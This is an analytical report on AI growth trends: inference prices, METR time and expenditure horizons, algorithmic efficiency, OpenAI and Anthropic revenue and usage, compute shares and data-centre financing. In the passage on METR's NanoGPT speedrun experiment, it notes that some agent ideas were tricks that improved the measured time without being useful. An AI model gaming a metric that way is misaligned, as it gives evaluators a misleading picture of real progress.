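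Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores rose about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Spending mattered much less in maths and software. A model that cost 10 cents to run on the maths test did about as well as a model from three months earlier that cost a dollar to run.

### Are agents getting more expensive per hour?

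METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, regardless of cost. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in December 2025 that this could mislead forecasters. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the time the task takes a human, to get an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. If the horizon triples in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, AI becomes less competitive with people even as it completes longer tasks.

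Ord read his numbers from a METR chart that plots the horizon of several models against spending. At the most economical point on each curve, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. Beyond that point, each extra dollar extended the horizon by less. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost about $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

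Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. If that continued, the delay between a task becoming possible and becoming affordable would grow. But Ord had data on only a handful of models, and he suspected that the prices METR used for OpenAI's models were too high.

Later evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models improved. On that estimate, inference bills have gone up because the tasks are longer. If the share stays constant and the horizon doubles every four months, the cost of a task at the horizon rises eightfold a year, but so does the cost of hiring someone to do it.

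Newer models alone can't explain the gap between 3% of the human cost and Ord's figure for o3, which is almost three times the human cost. Ord's highest figures are for models run until more spending hardly helps, and an ordinary run may stop well before that. Neither estimate includes the cost of checking the output. When half of all attempts fail, paying for two attempts raises the 3% to 6%, which is still cheap, but paying a person to spend an hour finding out which one worked costs far more than both attempts.

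It is unclear whether future gains will keep requiring longer runs. Reinforcement learning improves performance partly by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that if a model can solve a task at all, extra inference is often a more efficient way to solve it than extra reinforcement learning. But it considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning limited and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

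### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a more direct comparison. An agent and a person work on the same problem, and METR plots how much each improves the result for a given budget, which covers wages, AI costs and the computing power used in experiments. Agents usually make cheap early gains and then stall. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the person catches up and above which the person is better value.

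METR estimated the cost of speeding up training in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder, interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model both suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,500 per 1% gain, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

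The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated rate, a person would need $3,750 to gain 1.5%, so an agent that stalls at 1.5% has a horizon of at most $3,750. METR's estimates of the agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

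These amounts are far smaller than the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates went into the contest. The agents had a hard starting point, because contributors had already found the easier improvements. If the $250,000 paid for the whole 33-fold speed-up, each 1% gain cost only about $700 on average. Some of the agents' ideas were tricks that improved the measured time without being useful, although the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas could in principle be added to the project.

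The experiment cannot yet give a doubling time. Only two models had a meaningful horizon, and METR did not test later ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It also measured agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as a tool. A person who knows when to hand work to an agent might do better than both curves, but METR's earlier studies found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it.

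### Algorithmic efficiency as a cause

Prices can fall because chips improve, because sellers accept lower margins or because better methods need less computation. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes using open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. At a constant score, the cost of running the best-value open models fell 4.6-fold a year on science questions and 4.7-fold in maths. They divided these rates by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3-fold a year.

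By this method, better algorithms account for 48% of the total decline (measured in halvings) on the maths benchmark, hardware for 15%, and the difference between closed and open models for 37%, which Gundlach and colleagues interpret as the effect of competition. On the science benchmark, better algorithms account for 70%. Better algorithms here include better training data, networks that use only part of themselves for each token, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The result also depends on which models are counted, and there is no efficiency gain on the science benchmark when all open models are included, even those that are poor value.

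Better serving methods can contribute too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Other estimates of algorithmic efficiency concern training, and they vary much more. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation that uses a model's size, training data and date to predict how well it guesses the next word. From the effect of the date, they estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or fell nearly 3-fold a year.

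Predicting the next word is a narrow measure of ability, and it misses improvements in the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Estimates based on benchmark scores can include those improvements. They centre on about 6-fold a year but range from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Few models have both a known training compute and a close match in ability from another year, so a handful of pairs of models can change the result a lot.

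The highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, are for the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model. Matching a model is easier than setting a new record, because a developer can train on the earlier model's outputs, copy methods that worked and build a small model for the purpose. A developer trying to set a record has no stronger model to learn from. The compute needed to catch up can therefore fall 60-fold in a year while the gain at the frontier is 3-fold.

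Training and inference efficiency also don't always improve together. Training a smaller model for longer reduces the cost of running a model at a given performance, but training it costs more. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) depends on efficiency gains in training, while prices depend more on gains in inference.

### Which rate to use

The relevant price for a buyer is the cost of a correctly completed task on the buyer's own work, including failed attempts and checking. For a stable, well-defined job, a price fall of 5-fold to 13-fold a year is a reasonable guide to what switching models could save, though the savings shrink once the job is cheap. A buyer who never switches gets almost none of these savings. Total spending can still rise if lower prices lead people to use more.

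For a developer of frontier models, the training efficiency available to a leader and the 3-fold to 18-fold annual rise in the cost of record performance matter more. The developer can use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon rivals can offer something similar, and so how long it has to recover the cost of a new model.

Forecasters need to combine the two trends. Suppose the cost of frontier performance rises *a*-fold a year, while the price of a fixed performance falls *b*-fold. A capability that arrives one year later starts out *a* times as expensive, so it takes an extra log *a* / log *b* years to come within the same budget. Capability at a fixed budget therefore doubles more slowly than at the frontier:

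doubling time at a fixed budget = frontier doubling time × (1 + log *a* / log *b*).

If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon available at a fixed cost doubles more slowly. It doubles every 5.9 months if the cost of running frontier models rises 3-fold a year and the price of a given performance falls 10-fold, and every 11.2 months if the cost rises 18-fold and the price falls 5-fold. These figures are only illustrations, because they apply costs from question-and-answer benchmarks to METR's horizons.

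To judge whether AI will replace paid work, it is also better to compare its cost with a human's than with a fixed budget, since an employer would pay more for a week's work than for an hour's. If Redwood Research is right that AI's cost has stayed near 3% of the human cost, the price of inference adds little delay to METR's trend. If that percentage instead tripled every year, it would take a little over three years for AI to cost as much as a human on the longest tasks it can do.

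## How fast is the use of AI growing?

The number of people and firms that use AI is growing far more slowly than the amount each of them uses. The number of weekly ChatGPT users took about 14 months to double up to September 2026, and the share of American firms using AI would take about 28 months to double at its recent pace. Anthropic's quarterly revenue doubled about every 3.3 months over the year to September. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents roughly every month.

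One identity links these measures:

spending = users × tokens per user × price per token.

If a quantity is the product of several others, its doublings per year are the sum of theirs, with a halving counted as −1. Suppose that each year the number of users doubles once, tokens per user double three times, and the price per token halves once. Total tokens then double 1 + 3 = 4 times a year, or every three months, and spending doubles 4 − 1 = 3 times a year, or every four months. Revenue and token counts can therefore rise quickly while the number of users rises slowly.

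### People and firms

The number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown more slowly in percentage terms since March 2025 than it did before. It rose from 100 million in November 2023 to about 500 million at the end of March 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the November 2023 and October 2025 figures.

| Period | Weekly users | Doubling time |
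|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to March 2025 | 100 million to 500 million | 7 months |
| End of March to early October 2025 | 500 million to 800 million | 9 months |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 19 months |

ChatGPT's growth has slowed in absolute terms too, from about 48 million additional weekly users per month in the middle period to about 36 million in the latest. Some of the slowdown may come from people choosing rival chatbots, which these figures leave out. Outsiders can't check the counts, and they don't measure how much each person uses ChatGPT, so someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

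The best regular data on firms' use of AI come from a US Census Bureau survey. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August. That is a doubling time of about 28 months, though rounding alone makes this uncertain. The doubling time would be about 35 months if the true shares were 18.4% and 21.6%, and about 23 months if they were 17.6% and 22.4%.

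The series starts in November 2025 because the bureau changed its question that autumn. It had asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and roughly 10% said yes. The new question covers any business function, so a builder who uses a chatbot only to write advertisements now counts. The share jumped to 18% with little change in what firms were doing. Joining the old series to the new one, from 10% in September 2025 to 22% in July 2026, would give a doubling time of about nine months instead of 28.

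A share must also level off because it can't exceed 100%, and from 22% it can double only twice more. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the next doubling, to 44%, would take about 33 months, but with a ceiling of 40% the share would never reach 44%.

Adoption can still be very fast within a small group. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026 and 25% in August, a doubling about every six weeks. In 6% of the August papers, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may reflect a greater willingness to admit using AI, and the 25% share can double only twice more before it reaches 100%.

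### What customers pay

AI companies often publicise a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculates its own. The company annualises usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from one month, so approximately

run rate = 13 × usage charges in 28 days + 12 × subscription charges in a month.

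A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so the number of weekends doesn't affect the result. But a one-off burst of usage worth $1 million adds $13 million to the run rate. Anthropic bases the figure on internal data that no outside party has verified.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Basis | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Analysts' report | – |
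| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | Analysts' report | 2 months |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Press, unnamed source | 4.5 months |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | Company filing | 16 months |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing | 5 months |

The first two values appear in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. News reports, including Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), made the third public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives the last two from the company's disclosures.

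The rise from $9 billion to over $65 billion took seven months, which gives a doubling time of 2.5 months. Most of that growth came before June. From late May to the end of October, the doubling time was longer, at about six and a half months. The 16-month figure is the least reliable in the table, because it compares a press report of "over" $65 billion with a company figure from only two months later.

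OpenAI has published less. Its finance chief put the run rate at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, a doubling in about seven months. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report of more than $40 billion, which implies a similar pace. On 29 September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion. Growth from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would mean doubling in about two months, but the August figure may have already been out of date, or the two reports may have used different definitions. Measured from the end of 2025, the September report implies a doubling in five months. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing and expects to list in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, so the public can't yet check these figures against its accounts.

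Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the registration statement for its stock market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025. Revenue therefore doubled every 3.7 months from 2023 to 2024 and every 3.4 months from 2024 to 2025. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of the interim ones, so the yearly totals are the firmest figures available. Regulators do not vouch for the filing's contents, according to the standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

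The quarterly figures show when growth sped up and slowed down. The 2025 quarterly figures below are calculated from the annual total, the half-year figures and the 1,206% growth over nine months reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | – |
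| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | 5.3 months |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 2.5 months |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 2.3 months |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 5.4 months |

Growth of 47% in the third quarter of 2026 was a sharp slowdown from the previous two quarters, as news coverage said, but it almost exactly matched the growth rate of late 2025. The first half of 2026 therefore looks like a surge, and anyone who projected from a doubling time based on those six months alone would have badly overestimated third-quarter growth.

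Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the increase in revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, emphasizes competition more. He writes that users disliked several versions of Claude but were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. He adds that some people claim usage dips in the third quarter regardless. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. October's $10 billion rise in the run rate fits that prediction, but this is only one month of data.

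Revenue is an imperfect measure of use even when the accounts are accurate. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to an AI model and keeps $20. The model's developer can record $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost, or record only $80 as revenue. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic uses the first, or gross, method, which makes its revenue look larger compared with companies that use the second. Growth rates are still comparable as long as the share of sales made through cloud companies stays the same.

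Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic estimates, according to Mint, that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that used Claude's answers to train their own models.

### Why OpenAI's researchers double their spending monthly

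According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of coding-agent work a day by mid-August, and the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Both figures are based on list prices, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

The growth came in stages. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart reaches about $150 by June, stays nearly flat into July and then climbs steeply. The July figure in OpenAI's data is $162. The doubling times below are approximate because some of the values and dates come from reading a chart.

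| Period in 2026 | Median spending per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to early June | $14 to $150 | 3 weeks |
| Early June to mid-July | $150 to $162 | About a year |
| Mid-July to mid-August | $162 to $600 | 2 weeks |
| Late March to mid-August | $14 to $600 | 26 days |

Epoch AI's estimate of a doubling roughly every month is close to the average for the whole period, but spending didn't grow at that rate in any of the three stages.

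The small starting point helps to explain the speed. Going from $14 a day to $28 takes one or two extra requests, while going from $300 to $600 takes a change in how someone works. A median can also jump when a habit spreads. If 45 of 100 researchers spend $600 a day on agents and the other 55 spend $14, the median is $14 and the average is $278. If ten of the light users then become heavy users, the median rises 43-fold to $600, while the average rises only 21%, to $336. Real spending is less sharply divided, but in a group that is just taking up a new tool, the median will tend to grow faster than the total.

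A new model probably caused the latest jump. Willison guesses that OpenAI's staff gained access in late July to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may be a one-time step. The dollar figure would also rise if the new model cost more per token, even if researchers used no more tokens.

A breakpoint fit can turn a step like this into a growth rate. Suppose spending stays at $150 a day, climbs to $600 over 30 days as staff switch to a new model, and then stays there. If the data end when the climb does, the best fit puts the breakpoint at the start of the climb and gives a doubling time of 15 days. With 60 more days of data, the same two doublings would be spread over 90 days. Both fits describe the recent past correctly, but the first would be a poor forecast. OpenAI's series ended about a month after the steep climb began, so it can't show whether the growth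 was a step or a lasting trend.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The ratio was below one before June, so it doubled at least once every seven weeks. As Tunguz points out, 3.1 workdays is about equal to one agent per researcher running around the clock, although the time is spread unevenly because many researchers run several agents at once.

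### Tokens processed

Token counts come closest to measuring the amount of work AI does, but companies publish few of them. Google, which has published some of the largest, processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across its products in spring 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. The monthly count doubled about every two months in the first year and every three and a half months after that. These figures are more than a year old, and they include AI features that Google added to search and other products whether or not users asked for them.

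The most detailed recent data again come from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports how many tokens its staff generated with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The table shows how much median use among active users grew in four departments between November 2025 and June 2026.

| Department | Growth in output tokens | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 56-fold | 1.2 months |
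| Customer support | 32-fold | 1.4 months |
| Engineering | 27-fold | 1.5 months |
| Legal | 13-fold | 1.9 months |

This growth happened before the July jump in researchers' spending, so a single new model can't account for all of it. Much of it came from a switch in tools. The average OpenAI employee generated less than 10% of their tokens with Codex until August 2025, and more than 85% by June 2026. Agents such as Codex generate far more tokens than chatbots because they may test and revise their work many times before returning a result. Codex generated 99.8% of the company's output tokens.

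Token counts can greatly exaggerate growth in useful work. An agent often rereads everything it has done so far before each new step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 100 steps produces 100,000 tokens of new material but reads about 5 million. Doubling the steps to 200 doubles the new material but quadruples the reading, to about 20 million tokens. A company that counts input tokens would report much faster growth than one that counts only output, as OpenAI does in these figures. Cost rises more slowly than the input count because developers can store earlier text, which makes it cheaper for the agent to reread.

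Tokens from different models aren't equivalent either, because models differ in size and in how many tokens they use to solve the same problem. When a newer model uses fewer, the token count falls even though customers get just as much done.

Some firms have encouraged employees to use more tokens for the sake of it, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Where employers reward token use, token counts partly reflect that incentive. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, Uber promoted heavy use, went through its annual AI budget in four months, and then capped what each employee could spend. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks after employees outside engineering had used it for jobs such as turning PDF files into slides.

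Falling prices also let token use grow faster than spending. ITPro cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents on 5 September. A firm could therefore have doubled its token use over the summer without spending more.

### Why use per user grows faster

Existing customers account for an estimated two thirds of Anthropic's revenue growth over the past year. The company's filing puts revenue over the latest 12 months at about 13 times that of the year before. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the filing also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If both figures cover the same customers and dates, every $100 of revenue a year ago has become $1,300, with $900 from existing customers and $400 from new ones. Existing customers then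 contributed $800 of the $1,200 increase. This is only an estimate, because companies define retention in different ways.

The growth in large customers seems to be evidence of the opposite. The number of customers who had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, doubling every 3.3 months. But a firm whose yearly bill rises from $50,000 to $150,000 joins that count without being a new customer. And a firm that gives Claude to 1,000 employees instead of 10 has a hundred times as many users, but is still counted as one customer spending more. Spending per firm can therefore grow much faster than use per person.

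OpenAI's internal figures avoid that problem because they follow individuals, and they show the same pattern. The main reason is that agents have made the amount of AI a person uses depend less on their own time. Someone chatting with a model can use it only as fast as they can read and type, but someone who hands work to agents can run many at once and leave them running overnight. By June 2026, the top 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

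People have also started to give AI longer jobs. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026 a quarter of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, and 70% had made one that would take more than an hour. These estimates are rough because an AI model made them from a sample of 0.1% of users. Longer jobs usually take more tokens, so use can rise even if the number of requests does not.

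The number of users, by contrast, is running into limits. About six billion people are online, so ChatGPT's weekly users could double just over two more times at most. Many of those people live in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, and those who haven't signed up yet are probably harder to win over than those who signed up first.

New products are an exception. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of individual Codex users who weren't software developers rose 137-fold. It doubled every 1.4 months, about as fast as tokens per employee grew at OpenAI. Codex started with almost no such users and could draw on the hundreds of millions of people who already used ChatGPT. Many of these new agent users were therefore existing AI users who had started to use AI more intensively.

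OpenAI's researchers are also a poor guide to how quickly everyone else will increase their use. They get new models early, know how to use them and don't pay the bill. Uber let its employees use as much AI as they liked for four months, then ended this when it saw the cost.

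## How do the rates fit together, and how long can the fastest last?

The fastest rates in AI are for spending and revenue at a few companies, and the slowest are for the share of firms that use AI and the cash available to build data centres. The table lists the main rates from fastest to slowest. A "record" is the highest or lowest value reached so far, such as the longest time horizon, and a "ratio" is one quantity divided by another, such as chip performance per dollar.

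| Quantity | Doubling or halving time | Period | Source and date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers | About 1 month | 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Flow |
| Cost of a task at fixed performance | 3.2 months (halving) | Since 2023 | Emberson and Roodman, September 2026 | Record |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | 3.3 months | Year to September 2026 | Anthropic's accounts, autumn 2026 | Flow |
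| 50% time horizon, latest estimate | 3.6 months | Recent models | Press reports on METR, November 2026 | Record |
| Training compute, leading language models | 5.2 months | Since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Record |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 5.5 months | Latest year | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Stock |
| 50% time horizon, full series | 6.5 months | 2019–2025 | METR, January 2026 | Record |
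| Computing power of the largest data centre | 7 months | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Record |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | About 8 months | 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Ratio |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | Since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Flow |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 14 months | To September 2026 | Company and press figures, September 2026 | Stock |
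| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | 16 months | April 2023 to March 2026 | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Flow |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | Since 2023 | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Ratio |
| Share of US firms using AI | 28 months | November 2025 to July 2026 | US Census Bureau, August 2026 | Share |
| Operating cash flow of the same five companies | 40 months | April 2023 to March 2026 | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Flow |

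The fastest rates can't last long. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of coding agents a day in August. If that doubled every month, it would reach about $2.5 million a day within a year. Anthropic's revenue has more room to grow, but two more years at its recent rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a quarter, nearly a third of American economic output.

### Multiplying the rates

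Effective compute combines two rows of the table. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year. That is 3.9 to 4.9 doublings a year, or one every two and a half to three months.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the efficiency gain, since estimates based on benchmark scores range from no gain to 50-fold a year. Effective compute could therefore be doubling as slowly as every 5.2 months or as quickly as every 1.5 months.

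The two factors also overlap. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute, so slower growth in compute would probably slow the gains in efficiency too. Studies that compare a model's scores with its known training compute also count the gains from any compute they miss, such as undisclosed reinforcement learning, as gains from better methods. If the growth rate for training compute includes that compute, multiplying the two factors counts it twice.

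The calculation is still useful for seeing what happens when one input slows. Suppose efficiency keeps improving threefold a year while annual growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold, the rate for new chips. Effective compute would then double every 4.1 months instead of every 3.1. If time horizons slowed in proportion, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.8. The slowdown would be larger if efficiency gains also slowed. However, nobody has shown that time horizons track effective compute this closely.

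### When a fast rate meets a slow one

A quantity that draws on a larger total can't outgrow it forever. If the part grows *f*-fold a year, the total grows *s*-fold and the part starts as a fraction *p* of the total, the part would need everything after

log(1/p) / log(f/s) years.

Training compute has been growing 5-fold a year and new chip capacity 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of the world's capacity should double every year. If the largest run used 3% of that capacity, the largest run about five years later would need all of it.

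The true share is probably lower than 3%. Grok 4, the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year, so the run would take 40,000 H100s a full year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. The stock tripled that year, which suggests about 9 million at mid-year. Grok 4 therefore used roughly 0.4% of a year of the world's AI computing.

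Going from 0.4% to 100% takes about eight doublings, so the lines would meet around 2033. If the stock kept tripling, as it did in 2025, they would meet around 2036.

A developer would run short of chips well before that, because it needs them for more than training the final model. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A laboratory's total compute use is therefore a better guide to how much room it has left. The table compares the compute used by five leading laboratories with two estimates of the world's working stock, based on different assumptions about how long new chips take to install.

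| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share if 16 million were operating | Share if 12 million were operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
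| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% | 51% |

Between half and two thirds of the world's AI compute was therefore used elsewhere. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and uses such as image generation, robotics and social media recommendations. The leading laboratories can keep growing faster than the industry by outbidding these other users. Anthropic did so in 2026 when it agreed to rent SpaceXAI's entire Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

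How long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep expanding their computing power faster than the world does depends on the gap between the growth rates. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

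Newer figures shorten that time. Epoch AI reported in November that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. By the September estimates, the two companies together had 18% of a world stock of 16 million. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would hold all of it around the end of 2029, about two years earlier than if the world stock kept tripling.

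OpenAI's plans imply slower growth than that. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before. Its computing power would grow faster than its power capacity because of better chips.

Once the leading laboratories have absorbed most of the spare capacity, their compute can't grow faster than chip production for long. To keep quadrupling compute each year, the industry would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year, even if chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7 trillion in 2029, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

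Compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. The stock of compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was new at the end of the year. If buyers spent the same amount the next year on chips that provided 49% more compute per dollar, the stock would still roughly double.

### How long a training run can be

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an undated analysis of leading language models since 2020, finds that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. More and better chips leave a twofold yearly growth in training compute unexplained, and longer runs account for about half of it. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year and double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2.

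Epoch AI considers training runs of much more than a year unlikely under current conditions. If its fitted trends continue, the leading runs will reach that length in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. Only 19 models have known values for both training time and compute.

The reason to keep runs short is that everything else is improving. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and has to settle its chips, budget and methods on the day the run begins. Starting earlier gives the model more training time, but starting later gives it better chips and methods. If those choices together improve *g*-fold a year, a run of *L* years produces effective compute in proportion to L / g^L. This is greatest when

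L = 1 / ln g.

With a threefold gain in efficiency and a 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar, *g* is about 4.5 and the best run length is eight months. If the budget also grows 3.5-fold a year, it falls to a little over four months. Epoch AI cites a scenario from its earlier work, with similar assumptions, in which runs shouldn't exceed six months. Runs could therefore reach this limit well before 2029.

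The limit on run length could loosen if progress slowed in areas other than chips. If only chips were still improving, the same formula would put the best length at two and a half years. Developers can also add chips or change their methods partway through a run, which the formula doesn't account for. In Epoch AI's projection, the trends meet in 2031 if runs can last three years.

Developers can also use more chips to make up for shorter training runs. Google and OpenAI spread the training of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 over several clusters, so the largest single site doesn't limit the size of a run. But a developer that replaces time with chips reaches the limit of its growth sooner.

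### Paying for the chips

Capital spending has been growing faster than the cash that normally pays for it. Since spring 2023, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has risen about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, has risen about 23%. In June Epoch AI projected that the group's combined capital spending would overtake its operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it, but Microsoft was not projected to do so until 2028. The projected date for the group ranges from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on the start date of the data used to fit the cash-flow trend.

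The surplus can shrink quickly. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the 12 months to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). Its operating cash flow rose 30% over the same period.

Companies can keep building after they pass that point. All five remain profitable, since they pay for a data centre upfront but deduct its cost from profits over several years. They can also sell shares or borrow. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

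A young company with little history of steady profits can borrow heavily too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt Broadcom backs, but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't back, partly because those lenders are repaid last.

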